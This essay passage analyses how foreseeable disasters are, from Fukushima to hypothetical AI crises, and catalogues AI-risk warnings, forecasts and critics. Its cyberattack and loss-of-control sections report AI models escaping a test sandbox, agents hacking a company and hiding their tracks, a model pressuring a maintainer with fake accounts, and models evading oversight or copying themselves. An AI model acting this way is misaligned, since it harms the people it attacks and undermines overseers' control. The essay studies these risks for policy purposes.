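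The mathematics of ruin is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that a given action carries a risk of ruin. Most scientists who have studied genetically modified crops consider the approved ones about as safe as other crops. Tetlock and colleagues point out that deciding which scenarios to take seriously still requires judging their probability. The principle also gives no clear answer when both choices carry a risk of ruin. For example, a ban on research into dangerous viruses might prevent an accident but delay the vaccine for a natural pandemic.

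### What buffers cost

Barth and Schreft accept that policymakers must weigh the cost of general preparation. Suppose, for example, that a company could earn 5% more a year by investing its cash than by keeping it in reserve. Each dollar in reserve then costs five cents a year. If the only threat is a shutdown with a 2% annual probability, the reserve pays for itself only if each dollar prevents more than $2.50 of losses in a shutdown (0.05 ÷ 0.02).

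But cash is useful in many kinds of crisis. If the company faces five independent threats of 2% each, the chance that at least one happens in a given year is about 9.6%, and each dollar then has to prevent only about 52 cents of losses. This is the strongest argument for buffers, because a company can be quite wrong about each threat and still have a good idea of how often it will need money. Taleb and Spitznagel have a good point, though, that if the company expects a government bailout, the reserve saves it little and holding one looks like a waste.

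The calculation still needs a rough total probability, so a buffer reduces but doesn't remove the need for forecasts. Choosing the kind of buffer also requires some idea of the threat, since a seawall doesn't help a business when customers stay at home. General Electric's engineers reportedly put the emergency generators of this reactor design underground to protect them from tornadoes, a common danger in the United States. Kinoshita explains in Japan SPOTLIGHT that the same choice left the generators exposed to floods in Japan.

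Precautions can also kill people. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimate that people used less heating as a result, and that this caused at least 1,280 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014, slightly more than the 1,232 deaths they attribute to the evacuation. The estimate doesn't prove that the shutdown was wrong, since it might have prevented a second accident.

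### If every disaster is a grey rhino

People who reject the excuse can make the opposite mistake and assign blame too readily. After almost any disaster, somebody can find a memo that warned of it, and people who call the disaster a "grey rhino" can use the memo to accuse those who failed to prepare. Kinoshita complains that Japanese journalists treated the slightest wrong assumption as incompetence or even deliberate negligence. They misunderstood the purpose of such assumptions. Nobody can build a reactor that withstands everything, so every design leaves some dangers uncovered, and sooner or later one of them will strike somewhere. When that happens, it doesn't by itself show that the designers chose the wrong limits.

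Critics who make this accusation also ignore the other threats the accused faced. In 2007 an earthquake damaged another TEPCO plant, in Niigata, so the company had good reason to put money and engineers into protection against shaking. The commission found that it was behind on that work too. A manager with ten plausible threats and the budget for three will leave seven uncovered. If one of the seven happens, the warning about it will look damning, and nobody will ask about the other six. Politicians are under similar pressure to concentrate on whatever went wrong last, because voters reward them for relief and hardly notice prevention.

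Blaming people too readily can make them less willing to learn about dangers. TEPCO resisted new safety rules partly because plaintiffs might use them against it, and NISA kept no records of its instructions on tsunami defences. If any written warning could be used against it in court, a cautious organisation will write fewer of them. The next inquiry will then find less evidence of what anyone knew, which will make it harder to refute the claim that nobody could have foreseen the disaster.

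To fairly accuse someone of failing to prepare, critics have to name a precaution that was available at the time and show that it was worth taking ahead of the alternatives. The case against TEPCO is stronger on protecting the power supply than on the seawall, which might have been in the wrong place. Protection against a blackout would have helped in an earthquake, a flood or a terrorist attack, and American regulators had already ordered plants in the US to prepare for a blackout.

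## What warnings about advanced AI are on record, and who disputes them?

Advanced AI has not caused a catastrophe, so anyone can list the warnings about it now, before hindsight affects which ones they choose. "Advanced AI" here means systems at or beyond the 2026 frontier, which can act on their own over long tasks and help build their successors. The warnings mostly concern cyberattacks, biological weapons made with AI's help, and humans losing control of AI. To be useful under the four tests of foreseeability, each entry has to show who gave the warning, when, and whether they attached a probability or a deadline, though most attached neither.

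### Warnings up to 2023

According to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote in 2014 that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He pointed people to that post in September 2026. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking companies to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. On May 30 of that year the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

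None of these three warnings gave a probability or a date. The 2023 statement still matters as evidence because the heads of three leading companies signed it, so they can't later say the danger never occurred to them.

The record should also include false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The 2023 call for a pause is harder to judge because it contained no prediction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense at the time because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from such weak models. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

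### Cyberattack

The record on cyberattacks includes incidents as well as warnings. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet. ABC News, drawing on reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, says that a swarm of about 700 AI agents then hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done, in order to complete the test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed other autonomous attacks by models that already had internet access. In every case, testers had removed safeguards to find out what the models could do.

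Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" in July during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI (2026) wrote in October that, in the most severe case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says nobody was harmed.

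Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed the July incident in simulation to test whether Mythos 5 had mistaken it for an exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The replays can't fully settle what happened in July, because the people in them really were simulated, but they make it hard to dismiss the incident as an innocent mistake about the setting.

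Amodei's September essay contains the most specific warning on record. He worries that "in 6–12 months" a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be between March and September 2027. The warning includes a mechanism, a rough estimate of the damage and a time range, which is more than Richard Clarke gave the White House in June 2001.

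Amodei's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, not what will happen. He gives no probability that a swarm will take over the internet, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if 2027 passed without a takeover. A fairer check is whether models have the necessary skills by then. They are improving fast. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on December 2 that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had built, a simulated network for practising attacks. Taking over the internet is a much larger task.

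### Biological misuse

The record on biological weapons is thinner, but it includes one warning that is old enough to check. In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026 without any known attack of this kind. The warning was more accurate about AI's capability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

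A future inquiry could call the 2023 testimony a false alarm if it looks at attacks, or a fairly good forecast if it looks at what the models could do. It might also conclude that the safeguards averted a disaster, since that was their purpose. The 9/11 Commission had the same difficulty with the plots that came to nothing in summer 2001.

Amodei returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to a summary on Damus, he thought one of Anthropic's models had proved "beyond doubt" that AI was now a tool of national strategic consequence, and he warned that biological risks and serious risks from autonomous AI might follow. He gave no odds or date. The only number for the biological risk comes from forecasters, whose median estimate for a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. That question covered every human cause, so their estimate for outbreaks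 caused by AI could be no higher.

### Loss of control

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Most of the warnings about losing control came within one week in September, and employees gave the first ones. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Jacob Coxon, also of Anthropic, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

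Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) dates Amodei's essay to September 12. It links to an earlier story whose headline puts one Anthropic researcher's estimate of the danger at more than 10%. Amodei's two reasons for slowing down were the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. He wrote that this process had begun across the industry and "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

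Altman followed on September 14 with a post, quoted in Scribner (2026), *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, warning that AI could go very badly if humans lose control of it, or if it gives one person, company or country enormous power. He didn't say how likely either outcome was. In the same post, he explained that his call to set a pace didn't mean stopping, and that progress would stay fast, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因* (2026). Three weeks later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reported his view that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm.

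The latest International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, is more reassuring. According to Axios, it concludes that today's systems aren't capable of making humanity lose control. For that to happen, Axios explains, AI would have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The panel wrote this before the summer's incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got into a real company's systems and tried to hide what they had done, showing at least the beginnings of two of these abilities.

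| Danger | Date | Who warned | Warning | Probability or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | September 12, 2026 | Amodei | A swarm of agents could take over the internet | Capable in 6–12 months; no probability |
| Cyberattack | September 15, 2026 | Krystal Jackson, a security analyst, to ABC News | Vague instructions might lead a swarm to attack hospitals | None |
| Biological misuse | July 2023 | Amodei, to the US Senate | Many more people could carry out large attacks | "Substantial risk" in 2–3 years |
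| Biological misuse | June 2026 | Amodei | Biological risks may follow cyber risks | None |
| Loss of control | May 30, 2023 | Heads of leading companies and many scientists | AI poses a risk of extinction | None |
| Loss of control | September 2026 | Anthropic researchers | AI could kill everyone | More than 10%, in one case |
| Loss of control | September 12, 2026 | Amodei | Self-improvement could outrun human control | None |
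| Loss of control | September 14, 2026 | Altman | Humans could lose control of AI | None |

Amodei accounts for half of the table's rows, and the Anthropic researchers worked for him, so the table contains fewer independent warnings than it seems to.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Amodei's claim about self-improvement is one of the few in the record that outsiders have checked. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October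 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

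METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, and at twice the old rate with it. But METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so the acceleration still comes from people working faster with better tools.

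Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. A court or an official inquiry might one day obtain the full version and compare what the company knew with what it told the public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, already finds one difference. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might be above two. The public sentence matched the central estimate but did not mention the company's uncertainty.

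The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had complained that Anthropic's argument in an earlier risk report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration at an early stage. On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

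Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to an October report covered in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In late November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told Stephen Morris of the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true if the effect was too recent to show in October's data, or if Kavukcuoglu was using the term more loosely. The two laboratories may also differ in how much AI has sped up their work. The evidence for a doubling comes from one company, and METR's lower figure for all developers is consistent with others having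 accelerated less.

METR's figures measure benchmark scores, not harm, and METR is unsure how closely those scores track what AI can do in the real world. Faster progress would matter for safety mainly because it would leave less time to find and fix problems like the ones AISI found in July.

### How probable is a catastrophe?

People in the field call their estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe "p(doom)". Axios lists estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Musk, 10% to 25% from Amodei, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, won't give a number but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". These figures don't measure the same thing, since some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.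 Few of them specify a time period. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, giving different groups different versions of a question about AI catastrophe. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2100.

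| Outcome | Who answered | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | Mean 16% |
| The same, because humans can't control AI | 661 AI researchers | 10% | Mean 19% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 AI researchers | 5% | Mean 14% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, before 2100 | Superforecasters; experts | 2.1%; 12% | Nearly sixfold gap between the groups |
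| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters; experts | 0.38%; 3% | Eightfold gap between the groups |

The researchers' mean estimates are far above their medians because a large minority gave high numbers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more.

Their answers are also inconsistent. Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI can't be more probable than extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, yet the group asked the narrower question gave a median twice as high. National security officials made a similar error in Friedman's study when they overestimated the probability of whatever the question proposed. A single percentage from such a survey therefore shows that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a 5% chance from a 10% one.

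Both surveys are older than the incidents of 2026, and opinions may have moved since. It is tempting to update them by pointing to AI's rapid progress, which many forecasters underestimated. But a forecast of harm combines two judgments:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes capable enough) × P(catastrophe, given that it does).

Suppose someone in 2022 thought there was a 50% chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2100 and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it arrived, for a total risk of 1%. If recent progress makes them certain that such AI will arrive by then, the total rises only to 2%. To reach Hinton's 10%, they would also have to become less confident that people can control it. The incidents are evidence about control, although most of them took place with the safeguards off.

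### The case against the warnings

Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, argues in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (2026) that the industry used talk of extinction to make AI seem inevitable and to avoid being held accountable for the damage it does. Richard Seymour makes a similar argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), saying that a technology powerful enough to destroy everybody also sounds worth an enormous investment. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed.

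The companies had a commercial motive to exaggerate. Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing when Amodei published his essay. But shares in AI companies fell on the Monday after it appeared, and President Trump made nearly the opposite accusation, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. In 1965, before the industry existed, the mathematician I. J. Good had already described machines that design better machines. A motive to exaggerate also doesn't show that a claim is false, particularly when a researcher gives up a job to make it or a government institute reports similar behaviour in its own tests.

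McNamee's point about accountability still holds. Executives who describe a disaster as a risk that comes with the technology have an excuse ready if it happens. He prefers to treat the hacks as ordinary wrongdoing, possibly even felonies, by companies that were at least negligent. One can accept that and still worry about what more capable models would do.

McNamee also argues that large language models may be a dead end because nobody can fix their error rate, and that AI has fallen far short of its promise. This is his weakest argument. Models that beat a government's hardest hacking test can do serious damage even if they often make mistakes, because an attacker can keep trying. McNamee does take the financial danger seriously, because he thinks the industry is so large that its failure could undermine the whole economy. That warning is also on record, dated October 23, 2026, and would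 be relevant to an inquiry into a crash.

Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that the hype about existential risk "is disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". Other sceptical analysts complained that the warnings are usually vague hypotheticals, and they are right about much of the record. "AI could kill us all" gives no mechanism, so nobody could act on it or prove it wrong. The complaint applies less well to Amodei's botnet warning, which is specific enough for network operators to prepare for. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, said he lent credence to the danger but that there was "a lot of uncertainty about how feasible the recursive feedback loop is".

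Another group of critics objects to what the warnings leave out. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. This is an argument about priorities, and it could be correct even if the risk of catastrophe were 10%. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, concludes from the same recent news that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. Such regulation would presumably also help with Lennard's concerns.

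Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. He disagrees about the remedy, because Amodei's company is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down. On this view, the warning may be accurate and is a reason to give Amodei less power.

### How governments have responded

The US government at first dismissed the warnings. On September 14, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He compared the people who voiced them to those who had said the same about climate change, and said that slowing down would endanger America's lead. His position then shifted, and on October 4 he set up a task force under the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026)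 reports. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) mentions two more American steps. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates something similar to Amodei's proposal that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. After a state visit in September, the White House also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. China had at first reacted badly. A headline listed beside EconoTimes' *Cyber attacks?* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times attacked Amodei's slowdown plan as a "Cold War" strategy. In November, Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint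 guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

Britain's main contribution is AISI, which published a report on what went wrong after its July incident and tightened the security and monitoring of its tests. The European Union has the most far-reaching law, the AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

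Amodei's November essay goes further, calling for legislation with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of AI's self-improvement, and a managed pace for all frontier development. He also argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, but it could redact most of the key evidence in METR's assessment. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

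## Which category would a sudden AI crisis fall into?

The best case for calling a sudden AI crisis a black swan is that it might come from technology nobody has invented yet. In his 2007 book, Taleb imagines a Stone Age thinker who must predict the future for the tribe's chief planner. The forecast will miss almost everything important unless it includes the wheel. But anyone who can picture a wheel well enough to forecast it already knows how to build one. If an AI crisis depends on an invention as new to us as the wheel was to the tribe, nobody can describe the crisis in advance.

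### The wheel and the atomic bomb

In 2026 the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi made a similar argument that nobody needs to worry about AI becoming smarter than people. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes it from a video. She sets aside cases where people use AI to do harm or where AI does harm by accident. She says the remaining scenarios depend on recursive self-improvement, in which machines learn to build machines smarter than themselves. She argues that nobody can say exactly what operations this would take, because anybody who knew would already have done it. She concludes that claims about smarter-than-human AI by 2030 are baseless and that there is "no rational basis for concern".

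Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at the same research institute in Stockholm, likes Taleb's passage and has quoted it several times. But Taleb uses the difficulty of forecasting to recommend humility, whereas Hattiangadi uses it as a reason not to worry. Her argument relies on only one fact about smarter-than-human AI, which is that it doesn't exist yet, so it would rule out concern about any technology that nobody has invented. It would also make economists' growth forecasts baseless, since economists expect most growth to come from new technology.

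Häggström's main example is nuclear energy. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of nuclear weapons, which nobody had yet built. By Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was right to dismiss the idea, and the letter to Roosevelt had no rational basis.

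The example refutes her argument as she states it, but not a weaker version of it. By August 1939 physicists knew roughly how a bomb might work. German chemists had split uranium the previous December, and experiments in early 1939 had shown that splitting it released more neutrons, which could split more atoms. Someone who demands only a plausible mechanism, not a complete design, could have taken the letter seriously then and still doubt today's claims about superintelligence. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport makes roughly this demand. He imagines a scientist who insists that we'll soon bring back the dinosaurs, and colleagues who want "a realistic and specific answer" about how.

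METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on new models, although it couldn't do the most important parts of training on its own. That is much better evidence than the dinosaur enthusiast has, but weaker than what physicists had about uranium in 1939. Hattiangadi's premise about operations is also weaker than it looks, because developers train a model and then find out what it can do, rather than writing out its abilities step by step. Nobody at OpenAI had to specify the operations that let its models beat AISI's hardest hacking test. So our inability to list the operations in advance is little evidence that an ability is far away.

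The wheel argument holds only for the exact form and date of an invention, which nobody can predict. The general kind of event was still foreseeable. A Stone Age planner could have guessed that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and could have asked how that would affect the people who carried them.

A better reason to call an AI takeover a black swan, at least if it had happened some years ago, is that nothing in the past would have "convincingly" pointed to it, as Taleb's first attribute requires. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the idea of machines dominating humanity to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, but novelists have imagined alien invasions too, and imagining something isn't evidence for it. A well-informed person in 2010 could have known all the stories about AI and had no evidence that it would act against its makers' wishes.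 The incidents of summer 2026 make it much harder to claim that such evidence is missing.

### Four hypothetical crises

This table applies the four tests of foreseeability to four possible sudden crises. The labels reflect the view of a well-informed observer in December 2026, and new evidence could change them.

| | Attack on infrastructure | Loss of control | Crash in AI investment | A failure nobody has described |
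|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated warning | Many, including Amodei's in September 2026 | Many, some older than the industry | Several since October 2024 | None, by definition |
| Stated odds | Only a time range for the capability | Medians from 0.38% to 12% for related outcomes | None, though Taleb gave sizes | None |
| False alarms | Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since 2012 | Hard to count, since few had deadlines | Share prices rose after the early warnings | None to count |
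| Power to act | Developers and network operators | Mostly developers and a few governments | Investors and financial regulators | Only through general precautions |
| Label for the class | White swan if moderate, grey swan if extreme | Grey swan | Grey swan, close to white | Grey swan |
| Label for the particular event | Grey swan | Grey or black swan, depending on the mechanism | Grey swan | Black swan |
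| What would change the label | Proof that officials thought an attack probable and left known weaknesses open | AI evading control with safeguards on, or years without serious incidents | Proof that regulators expected a crash and did nothing | An earlier description specific enough to act on |

### An attack on infrastructure

Criminals and governments already attack hospitals and power grids. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) cites the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million. AI allows more people to attempt such attacks, and more often. An attack on the scale of WannaCry is therefore a white swan, since it would be very surprising if nobody ever used AI for one.

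The botnet attack that Amodei warned about would do more than a thousand times the damage WannaCry did to the health service. People know such an attack is possible, but nobody has a good estimate of how much rarer it would be than a moderate one, so it is a grey swan. For the operator of a particular network, the attack that comes will also be a grey swan, because the operator knows that attackers look for weaknesses but not which one they will find.

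Reassuring assessments can go out of date, just as warnings can. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, finished his paper in February 2025 and called the hacking abilities of language models "rudimentary", while warning that they might improve. Less than two years later, models had beaten the hardest cyber range that a government institute had built. If a regulator were still relying on an assessment from early 2025 when an attack came, an inquiry should ask why nobody had updated it.

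Past false alarms are the best defence for anyone who prepared too little. In October 2012, Leon Panetta, then the US Secretary of Defense, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", and no such attack followed. But his warning was about human hackers, so the absence of an attack is weak evidence of what swarms of AI agents will do. If a document shows that a power company thought a large attack was probable within a few years and left known weaknesses unfixed, the attack would be a grey rhino for that company.

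### Why loss of control is a grey swan

Going by surveys of researchers and forecasters, loss of control isn't a grey rhino, even though the heads of the leading companies have publicly warned about it. A grey rhino has to be highly probable, and none of the survey medians is close to 50%. Someone who accepts Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% can consistently call it a grey rhino, but would have to defend that estimate first.

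Some experts also reject the picture of AI behind these estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects on society. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent. It is hard to call a danger obvious when informed people disagree this much about whether it is realistic.

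"Grey swan" fits better, since the sixfold gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of an AI catastrophe shows how poorly anyone knows the probability. A danger with this label can still be one we should take seriously. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a potential failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He complains that even well-qualified commentators on AI forget this. An event that kills 8 billion people has the same expected number of deaths as one that kills a hundred only if it is 80 million times less probable. By that standard, even the superforecasters' estimate of 2.1% is far too high to ignore.

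Häggström points out that Hattiangadi's conclusion could mean either that smarter-than-human AI by 2030 is very improbable, or that we should ignore the possibility whatever its probability. Price's principle rules out the second reading. The first requires evidence about how improbable such AI is, which a general argument about inventions can't provide.

The label also depends on what "loss of control" means. If it includes an AI agent breaking out of a test and attacking a company, that happened in 2026, and another case would not surprise anyone who followed the news. For humanity to permanently lose the ability to correct its AI systems, those systems would need capabilities that nobody has yet seen in full. After such a catastrophe, critics would probably cite the smaller incidents as proof that it was obvious, but those incidents show only that it was conceivable and that developers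 had something specific to fix.

Loss of control would be closer to a grey rhino if researchers found that AI can do the most important parts of model training without people, or that models repeatedly evade oversight in ordinary use with their safeguards on. The second finding would be significant because testers had removed safeguards in most of the known incidents. Years of widespread use of capable agents without serious incidents would be evidence against calling it a grey rhino, but weaker evidence if those agents were much less capable than their successors.

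A very fast crisis might never become a grey rhino, because people need time to neglect a danger. Suppose AI-driven progress raised the probability of a disaster from 5% to 80% within three weeks, and the disaster happened a week later. The danger would have been highly probable only briefly, leaving officials hardly any time to respond. It would be fairer to blame them for failing to prepare while the probability was 5%.

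The category of a particular crisis depends on whether anyone had foreseen how it would happen. If a model lost its developers' trust and copied itself to other computers, the event would match many written warnings and be a grey swan. It would be a black swan if people lost control by a route that no researcher had considered, even though loss of control in general was a widely recognized risk.

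### A crash in AI investment

Investors have had plenty of warning that AI shares could collapse, much of it from Taleb. investingLive's *Nassim Taleb warns that markets are more vulnerable now* (2024) reports that in October 2024 he called markets more vulnerable than at any time in 20 or 30 years. He compared the AI boom with the dot-com era, when the search engine AltaVista led the market before Google overtook it. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value in a day, or $589 billion. According to Fortune (2025), Taleb said afterwards that future falls could be two or three times as large, which would mean 34% to 51%, but he gave no date for them.

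An investor who responded by selling Nvidia would have missed a rise of more than 70%. Judging by figures in Fortune, the company was worth about $2.9 trillion after the fall, and it later passed $5 trillion. But Taleb mainly advised investors to insure themselves against a crash, and they could have done that while keeping their shares, losing only the cost of the insurance. In February 2026 he was still warning that the rally depended too heavily on a few companies and that insurance against extreme losses was too cheap, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End*.

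By October 2026 he was explaining why a market can keep rising while the danger grows. Internetua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that he told Bloomberg Television he thinks markets tend to move in whatever direction hurts the most investors. He also argued that the pioneers of a technology rarely profit from it. Apple helped create the market for personal computers and later came close to bankruptcy. Nobody can forecast which innovations will make AI really effective, or which company will own them. This is the wheel argument again, and it is stronger when applied to investing than in Hattiangadi's use of it, because an investor can be confident that AI will change the world without knowing whose shares to buy.

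A sharp fall in AI shares at some point is close to certain, given the history of technology booms. A crash large enough to damage the whole economy is harder to judge. Taleb's 2007 glossary lists stock market crashes as grey swans, and that seems right here. Stuff reprints an article from The Conversation that describes three kinds of grey swan that could end the boom:

- **Security shocks.** Somebody might use AI to design a toxin or a drone swarm, or to spread panic with a fake broadcast. The article also mentions a conflict over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, and considers this the closest to a white swan.
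- **Legal shocks.** A major court might rule that AI companies broke the law by training on other people's work, which could lead to enormous claims for damages.
- **Innovation shocks.** A free and powerful model might destroy the profits of the companies that now lead the industry. Investors feared something like this in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a relatively cheap model.

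The article says that people "don't (or won't)" prepare for grey swans. That adds neglect to the definition and makes grey swans harder to distinguish from grey rhinos. Keeping the two terms separate is better because an investor can prepare carefully for a grey swan and still suffer when it comes.

A crash would matter well beyond the AI industry. According to the article, seven large technology companies made up about 40% of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares. If those seven lost half their value and the other companies' values didn't change, the index would fall by 20%. A future inquiry could ask whether regulators had expected such a fall and what they had done to protect pension funds and lenders. If records showed that regulators had thought a crash probable and done nothing, the crash would be a grey rhino for them. If the fall was modest and the damage stayed within the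 industry, Barth and Schreft would call it a duck.

### A failure nobody has described

Nobody can give an example of the fourth crisis, because describing one would remove it from the category. Taleb told Ferriss (2023) that he gets upset when people ask him where the next black swan is, because the question shows they haven't understood the idea.

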